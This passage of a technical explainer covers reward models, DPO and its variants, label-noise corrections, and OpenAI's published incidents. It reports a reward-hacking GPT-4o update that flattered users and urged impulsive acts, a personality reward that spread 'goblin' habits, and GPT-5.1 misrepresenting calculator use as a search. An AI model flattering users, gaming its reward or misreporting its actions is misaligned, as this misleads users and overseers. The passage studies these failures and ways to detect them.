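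Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored it above the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. When Meta released it, the number of users hardly changed, but their engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

That threshold is based on one failure in one product, so other developers would need to find their own. Engagement is also a questionable stand-in for quality, since people may spend more time with a chatbot that isn't good for them.

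### Capping the reward and checking with people

A developer can also reshape the reward so that extreme scores bring little benefit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares each response with several reference responses to the same prompt and uses the average probability that it would win:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{\,m}\big)$$

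Here $M$ is the number of reference responses, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. If the references all score 1, a response that scores 2 gets a reward of 0.73, one that scores 5 gets 0.98, and one that scores 9 gets 0.9997. Raising the score from 5 to 9 adds less than 0.02 to the reward, so training pushes the policy only weakly towards ever stranger high-scoring responses.

The cap keeps the order of scores for a prompt, so a response that the reward model overrates still scores higher than a better one. The cap may also slow learning later on, because once most of the policy's responses easily beat the references, their rewards are all close to 1 and vary little. Combining several reward models can remove some wrong rankings, but not those that all the models share.

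A developer needs evidence from outside the reward model to know when to stop optimising. Before the public launch, Nie and colleagues had people compare each new version with the previous one. The reward model rated the new version better in 53.6 to 57.6% of cases, but people preferred it in only 50.2 to 52.5%, so the reward model consistently overstated the improvement.

A team can do the same during training by saving the policy at regular intervals and asking people to compare its responses with the starting policy's, without telling them which is which. If the reward keeps rising while the human win rate falls, the team should go back to an earlier version. A fall in the win rate is hard to detect reliably with small samples. A drop from 60% to 55% is only about 1.4 standard errors with 400 independent comparisons per version, and about 2.3 with 1,000.

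Annotators who see one pair at a time can also miss habits that are harmless in any single response but become a problem when repeated. They would have no reason to object to one reply that begins with "Okay", but a count of opening words across a few hundred replies would show that the policy overuses it.

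## What DPO takes over from the same comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model, but it fits the same Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons, using scores computed from the policy itself. It may therefore have some of the same failures as reward models.

### From the best policy to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that RLHF uses, which is to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy is

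$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, we can use the formula to rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

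$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

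$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels, just as adding 10 to every score for the Paris question changed nothing. DPO then puts the policy it is training in place of $\pi^*$ and minimises the usual loss:

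$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

The implicit reward is $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the policy 20 times as likely as the starting model to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then 0.30 and −0.07, and the gap of 0.37 corresponds to a prediction that 59% of annotators would prefer the chosen response.

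Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, DPO's implicit rewards can represent any reward function, apart from the arbitrary shift for each prompt. In theory, DPO can learn whatever an ordinary reward model can, including annotators' biases. Like an ordinary reward model, it also assumes that preferences fit a single scale and that the annotator's identity doesn't matter.

### How far a 60/40 split moves the policy

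Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that the best gap between two implicit rewards is the log-odds of the labels. If 60% of annotators choose response B over response A, the gap should be 0.405, the same as for an ordinary reward model. Dividing this gap by $\beta$ gives how far the policy has to move. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the result is 4.05, so the policy's odds of writing B rather than A should rise by a factor of $e^{4.05}$, or nearly 58.

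| Share of annotators who choose B | Best gap in implicit reward | Change in odds, β = 1 | Change in odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | None | None |
| 55% | 0.20 | × 1.2 | × 7.4 |
| 60% | 0.41 | × 1.5 | × 58 |
| 73% | 0.99 | × 2.7 | × 21,000 |
| 90% | 2.20 | × 9 | × 3.5 billion |
| 100% | No finite value | No limit | No limit |

If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, the ideal policy at $\beta$ = 0.1 writes B about 98% of the time when it writes one of the two, even though 40% of people prefer A. With $\beta$ at 1, the policy would reproduce the 60/40 split. RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model and the same $\beta$ has the same ideal policy as DPO.

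The last row is more of a problem for DPO. In a dataset with one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) summarises a 2023 argument by Azar and colleagues that when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, the KL penalty stops constraining DPO, which then overfits the comparisons. This happens because $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move to reach a given gap, but a unanimous pair calls for an infinite gap whatever the value of $\beta$.

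An ordinary reward model has no finite optimum for such a pair either. But its training ends with finite scores, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves to get higher scores. DPO has no second stage, so only short training and contrary labels on similar pairs limit how far its policy moves.

Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, called IPO, which aims for a finite target:

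$$\text{loss} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, a unanimous pair should change the log-odds by 5, multiplying the odds by 148, while a 60/40 pair should change them by 1, multiplying the odds by 2.7. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO did not.

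IPO also drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), it maximises the average chance that the policy's response beats one from a chosen comparison source, minus a KL penalty. That average is a kind of Borda count, so the outcome still depends on which other responses are in the data.

The advantage is less clear in language models. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained two models with each method and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses. IPO's win rates were 2 to 3 points higher than DPO's when the benchmark corrected for response length, and about 1 point lower when it didn't.

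### Without a separate reward model

A team using RLHF can test the reward model before it affects any policy, but with DPO the policy has already changed by the time there are implicit rewards to test. The team can still calculate these rewards for held-out comparisons, but they don't directly show what the policy will write. If the starting model was 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, and training shifts the odds 58-fold toward the chosen one, the implicit rewards rank the pair correctly, but the policy is still about 17 times as likely to write the rejected response.

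The loss can also fall while both responses become less likely. If the policy becomes half as likely to write the chosen response and a hundredth as likely to write the rejected one, the gap is the same as if the chosen response had become 50 times as likely and the rejected one hadn't changed. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be of a kind no annotator has seen. In PPO, the reward model would score such responses once the policy began to write them. Standard DPO never samples from the policy during training, so they would go unscored.

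The comparisons often come from other models too. Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which the starting model writes both responses, but they note that developers would rather reuse public datasets. In their own experiments, a different, similarly trained model wrote the pairs of summaries, and an unknown model wrote the pairs of chatbot responses. To reduce the mismatch between that unknown model and the starting model, they first trained the starting model to imitate the chosen responses.

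*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) warns that implicit rewards are poorly calibrated for responses the starting model would rarely write. If a response's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its implicit reward at $\beta$ = 0.1 rises by 0.69, which is more than is needed to match a 60/40 split in preferences. The policy will still almost never write that response.

DPO can also overoptimise, following the same kind of curve as reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight fall in performance late in training and wondered whether overoptimisation was the cause. People therefore still need to check the policy throughout training, even when there is no reward model.

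### Why implicit rewards cope badly with rewording

Several earlier papers, including RewardBench, found that implicit rewards tend to rank new responses less accurately than ordinary reward models do. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason by training both kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same comparisons and loss, so that only the way of calculating the reward differed.

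In one experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. The researchers then tested both kinds of reward on paraphrases of these responses.

| Responses in the test | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
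| Paraphrased, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing. The implicit rewards had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

The researchers trace this to how each reward changes during training. An ordinary reward model calculates its score from an internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one usually raises the scores of the others. An implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of individual tokens. If training makes "Yes" more likely at the start of a response, it can make "Certainly" less likely, because the two words are alternatives for the same position. Training on the chosen response can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase.

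This experiment was deliberately simple, with only four chosen and four rejected responses. The researchers also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, and tested them on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Ordinary reward models lost accuracy on these responses too, but were usually more accurate than implicit rewards. On mathematics and code, whose subject matter was further from the training data, implicit rewards did equally well or better. Implicit rewards are therefore weak mainly on new wording rather than on unfamiliar material in general.

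Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit rewards are worse because the same model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle that asks for a route through a network of points, visiting every point once and returning to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, but the policy wrote no correct routes. A model can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to write them, which counts against the rival explanation. For the same reason, a developer can't infer how well a DPO policy writes answers from the accuracy of its implicit rewards.

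### DPO often matches PPO anyway

A method can produce a less accurate judge of responses without producing a worse policy. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on OpenAI's summary comparisons with both DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People comparing the two policies directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

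Part of the explanation may be that PPO is hard to run well. In a test with movie reviews, a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the true reward. Errors in a reward model can't explain PPO's lower reward in that case, so the shortfall must come from the optimisation itself.

For chatbot responses, the comparison with RLHF is less direct because Rafailov and colleagues could not get a public PPO model to beat the 2.8-billion-parameter base model from which they had started DPO. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well or better and needed far less computation to answer a prompt. These were small models from 2023, and a better implementation of PPO might have done better. Still, the results show that DPO's simpler training can make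 up for weaknesses in its implicit reward.

### Correcting for flipped labels

Qu and colleagues note that random label errors shift DPO's ideal gap, just as a 20% flip rate roughly halved the gap in an earlier example.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a correction in 2024, called rDPO. According to Cao and colleagues, it is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the true labels, but the developer must know the error rate in advance. The weights follow from that requirement. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flip at random, the corrected loss is

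$$\text{loss}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{loss}(\text{label as recorded}) - \varepsilon\,\text{loss}(\text{label reversed})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

With a flip rate of 20%, the recorded label gets a weight of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and the reversed label gets −0.2/0.6, or −0.33. If B is the true winner, 80% of the recorded labels are B and 20% are A. The total weight on B is then 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the total weight on A is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, so the flipped labels have no effect on average.

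These weights add a constant one third to the size of the ordinary DPO correction from each comparison, which the average doesn't show. Ordinary DPO pushes less and less as the gap widens, but the corrected version's push never falls below one third. It relies on contrary labels for similar pairs to cancel the excess, so a model that memorises individual pairs could move even further than with ordinary DPO.

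In Cao and colleagues' tests, DPO with the correction had a lower length-controlled win rate than ordinary DPO, at 28.1% versus 28.5% for a Mistral model and 37.3% versus 40.8% for a Llama model. The true error rate in the training data was unknown, so the correction may have been the wrong size.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

Newer methods try to estimate the reliability of each label during training. RE-PO, by Cao and colleagues, starts by assuming that every annotator is right a certain share of the time, such as 90%. It combines this with the policy's current prediction to estimate the chance that a label is correct. If the policy gives the annotator's choice a 20% chance of being the true preference, the estimate is 69%. If the policy gives it only 5%, the estimate falls to 32%, and training then pushes mostly in the opposite direction. RE-PO also updates each annotator's reliability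 to the average of these estimates across their labels.

RE-PO raised length-controlled win rates from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama. The datasets behind these results didn't identify annotators, so the method treated all labels as coming from one person. On MultiPref, where it could estimate the reliability of 227 annotators separately, it raised the win rates from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama.

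The method is circular because some of the evidence against the labels comes from the policy being trained on them. Cao and colleagues accept that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence, but they didn't see this with the two instruction-trained models they used.

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) had less success with RE-PO. It did worse than ordinary DPO on six of seven benchmarks when they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, though it did better with a smaller Qwen model. Their own method allows for ties, where neither response is clearly better, as well as correct and flipped labels. It compares each pair's implicit-reward gap with a running average. A high gap counts as evidence that the label is correct, a low one as evidence that it is flipped, and one near the average as evidence of a tie. For ties, training discourages a large gap.

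Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, this method won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on average, ahead of 55.5% for the next-best method. The size of the gain depends on the judge. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate on the Vicuna benchmark was 76.9% in the main results but 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Because the method measures the gap against an average, a pair can count as evidence for a flip when most gaps are large and positive, even if the policy ranks the pair the same way as the annotator did.

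Qu and colleagues instead reword each prompt by translating it into Chinese and back, then learn weights for the training pairs that make the policy's preferences agree across the two versions. This method doesn't need a set of clean labels, but a policy that always preferred the longer response would also be consistent across the two versions.

### Are the minority votes really errors?

All of these methods need a way to tell a mistake from a difference in taste. Suppose 60% of the labels for a pair favour B. Everyone could prefer B, with 40% of the labels wrong, or 60% of people could prefer B, with no labels wrong. RE-PO's formula gives the labels the same probability in both cases. But the policy's odds of writing B should rise without limit in the first case and 58-fold in the second.

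Agreement rates can at least put an upper limit on random labeling error. If everyone had the same true preferences and labels flipped independently, two annotators would agree 68% of the time with 20% of labels flipped, and 52% of the time with 40% flipped. An agreement rate of 73%, typical of the early OpenAI projects, rules out a uniform flip rate above 16%, and any real differences in taste would lower that limit. Cao and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40% of preference pairs may be "corrupted or inconsistent", but the kind of errors assumed in the noise models could not account for that many, at least in data like OpenAI's.

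Errors are also unlikely to be uniform, because much of the disagreement in *Diverging Preferences* seemed to come from taste. An annotator who likes short answers will disagree with the majority mainly when the responses differ in length. RE-PO, like Huang and colleagues' method, could then estimate that person's reliability as below 50% and count their vote for the shorter answer as evidence for the longer one.

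The published tests can't show whether RE-PO removes mistakes or minority tastes. Cao and colleagues added random flips to copies of a dataset and found that RE-PO's reliability estimates closely tracked the true values. Those flips were errors by design, so the result confirms only that the method works when its assumption holds. The higher win rates are ambiguous too. An AI judge applies one standard to every response, so a policy's score could rise because training removed mistakes or because it removed minority tastes that don't fit that standard.

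A more informative test would be to show low-rated annotators some of the same comparisons again. If they repeat their choices, the method has found people with different preferences, and a developer would need another reason to overrule them.

### A reward model against the labels

*When Data is the Algorithm* checked the preference labels in five popular DPO datasets by scoring both responses in every pair with a reward model called FsfairX. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2), the rejected response scored higher in 20 to 30% of pairs. The scores conflicted with fewer labels in the fifth dataset, which contains code with bugs deliberately inserted into the rejected versions.

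Many of these labels don't come from a person choosing between two responses. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored responses from 17 models and sometimes gave both responses in a pair the same score, which made the choice of winner arbitrary. People rated the HelpSteer2 responses, but the audit team created the pairs itself from mean scores. The ratings covered complexity and verbosity as well as helpfulness, so the response with the higher mean isn't necessarily the one annotators would have chosen.

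The reward model may have learned some of the errors it was supposed to detect, because its training data included UltraFeedback, one of the audited datasets, and TuluDPO contains many of the same pairs. The team compared it with a second reward model on two datasets and found similar distributions of score gaps, but this doesn't show that the two models' scores contradicted the same labels.

Even a fairly accurate reward model would contradict many correct labels. Suppose that 90% of labels are correct, that the reward model ranks 85% of pairs correctly, and that the two sets of errors are independent. The labels and the model would disagree on 22% of pairs, which is within the range the audit found. The label would be right in 61% of those disagreements, so a developer who discarded every contradicted pair would lose more correct labels than incorrect ones.

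The team trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each of the five datasets, with and without the contradicted pairs. Removing these pairs raised the average benchmark score in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Removing them from HelpSteer3, whose labels come from human comparisons, raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only HelpSteer3 pairs with large score gaps lowered the averages by 1.1 and 0.7 points, perhaps because this also discarded correct labels on close pairs.

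The filter alone was less successful when the team built a new mixture from the five datasets. The Llama model then averaged 51.7, compared with 54.0 when trained on unfiltered TuluDPO. Filtering by prompt quality as well raised the average to 54.2, and adding back pairs for underrepresented tasks raised it to 56.0. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, so a higher average shows that the remaining pairs were more useful for those skills but doesn't show whether their labels better matched what people prefer.

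To find out which side is right, a team needs several people to judge a sample of the contradicted pairs again without seeing either verdict. Yeh and colleagues had people judge pairs from HH-RLHF again and found both clear mistakes and subjective questions.

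## Two reward errors that reached ChatGPT users

Outsiders seldom learn how a reward went wrong in a commercial model. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a growing tendency across several models to mention goblins.

### A reward for thumbs-up ratings

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the updated ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes worse effects, including responses that fuelled anger and urged people to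 act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't say what that primary signal was or how much weight each signal had. In a shorter account published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

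The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but they could still do harm together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.4 points higher than a flattering one. If one change adds 0.3 points to the flattering answer's score and another adds 0.2, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but scores 0.1 lower after both. OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed, and it has not published results for a model trained without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward mattered.

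It can't explain all the flattery, because the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because that would have meant losing the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

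### Good results and some uneasy testers

OpenAI had checked the April update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive topics such as suicide | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
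| Trials with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, choices between two responses, how much people used ChatGPT | Users liked it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some thought it was slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The user trials were also poorly suited to finding it, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then used their approval as evidence that the training had worked. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both the training and the trials.

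The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. If that happened before the release, as their account implies, the testers had identified the problem fairly precisely. OpenAI released the update because user trials were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

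OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and to test for sycophancy before release. It also changed the reward for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

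These are large improvements, but the system card doesn't specify whether the same scorer produced both the reward and the test results. If so, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that scorer detects.

OpenAI also still had a commercial reason to reward approval. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

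### Would comparisons have prevented it?

A user who gives a thumbs-up sees one response and reports being pleased with it, without comparing it to a franker answer that might have been better. Users also choose which responses to rate, and they rate answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspected would make sycophancy worse. The GPT-4o episode is therefore only indirect evidence about reward models trained on comparisons.

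But comparisons might not have prevented the problem. The user trials included choices between two responses, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the new version's responses. Earlier research had already found that annotators tended to prefer agreement when comparing responses.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in a reward model that OpenAI had trained on comparisons by people much like ordinary ChatGPT users. They trained a language model to write rubrics, and rewarded the rubrics that led an AI judge to choose most like the reward model. One of the best rubrics included preferences for accepting the user's premise instead of questioning it, for an affirmative, confident tone, and for concrete results such as code or lists, even if they contained "minor inaccuracies".

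A second reward model was trained on comparisons by experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, and its rubric penalised invented details and excessive validation. This suggests that the choice of annotators matters, though the experts also judged different prompts and responses. The rubrics only approximate the reward models, since the judge agreed with the ordinary users' reward model on about 76% of new pairs.

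### Counting goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain this, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and the company took no action until the words became much more common with GPT-5.4.

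No benchmark score had dropped and no training metric had jumped. A single "little goblin" in a metaphor was easy to overlook, as was a single "Okay" at the start of a reply from Baldo and colleagues' counselling model.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. This didn't yet show that a reward was responsible, because the personality's system prompt asked for playful language, and people who chose it may have asked more questions about fantasy games.

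### Comparing responses to the same task

During reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses to the same task, and only some of them contain a given word. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for responses to the same task that contained neither.

Comparing all responses at once could have given the wrong answer, because some tasks get higher scores than others whatever the response. Here is an invented example with two tasks:

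| Task | With a creature word: number | With a creature word: average reward | Without one: number | Without one: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how a database index works | 10 | 6.5 | 90 | 6.0 |
| Invent a monster for a game | 60 | 3.5 | 40 | 3.0 |
| Both together | 70 | 3.9 | 130 | 5.1 |

Within each task, responses with creature words score half a point higher than those without. Reinforcement learning mostly reinforces differences within a task, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to mention creatures more often. When all tasks are pooled, responses with creature words score 1.2 points lower, which makes the reward seem to discourage them.

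In OpenAI's audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored responses with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the differences. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the words scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent and the words equally likely to score higher or lower in each, they would score higher in at least 16 of 21 about 1% of the time. This is weaker evidence when the reward has been picked as the most suspicious of many, but this one also belonged to the personality that produced most of the mentions of goblins.

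The audit doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the score. More playful responses might score higher and also mention goblins more often. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the otherwise identical responses, but it doesn't report doing so. The policy would learn to use the words more often either way, since training makes everything in a high-scoring response more likely.

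OpenAI also doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward. It could have used a reward model trained on human comparisons, an AI judge with written instructions, or something else, so we can't conclude that annotators caused the goblins. There is little outside work to compare it with. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* calls the training of model personalities largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

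### From one personality to all of them

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy system prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked the words during training with and without that prompt, and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions doubled from 40 to 80 per thousand responses with the prompt, they might also have doubled from 0.5 to 1 without it. The second increase is much smaller, but it affects far more responses.

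OpenAI's explanation includes a feedback loop, in which developers train later models to imitate an earlier model's responses. A habit that one reward encouraged can therefore persist without that reward. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

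OpenAI notes that responses mentioning goblins can also end up in preference data. Comparisons may not correct the habit, because if both responses in a pair mention a goblin, choosing either one doesn't penalize it.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and the model used those words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to instruct Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

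All of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own data, which nobody outside the company has checked. The main findings are consistent with each other, but OpenAI didn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether it still mentioned goblins.

### Looking for reward errors around a release

OpenAI has since described two broader ways to find unwanted behaviour. One is to take recent real conversations before a release, remove the old model's last response and have the new model write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested this on about 1.3 million conversations, comparing forecasts for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour with what happened after release. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common,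 the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

Replaying conversations should work well for detecting verbal habits, because both models answer the same prompts and a simple word count would show the difference, provided someone runs one. In these tests, OpenAI's automated search would have caught GPT-5.1 using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The company says this was the only new misbehaviour it identified in the traffic it studied, which included GPT-5.1's. Because the search was for misconduct, it presumably missed the habit of mentioning goblins.

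The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. It generates only one new response per conversation, so it doesn't show how a user would react to an hour of flattery.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes the other method, which uses those reactions after release. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then try to work out whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT ended eight turns in a row with the same offer to continue, which was harmless at first but became annoying with repetition. The method could catch many reward errors that nobody had thought to test for. It seems less likely to catch flattery, since a flattered user's mood may well improve.

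People outside OpenAI can run a less accurate version of the replay test. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outsiders depend on what the company publishes to learn about problems that only it can see. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misbehaviour sooner. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company intends to publish even before it has fully explained or fixed a problem. In the goblin case, about five months passed between the first word count and the public explanation.
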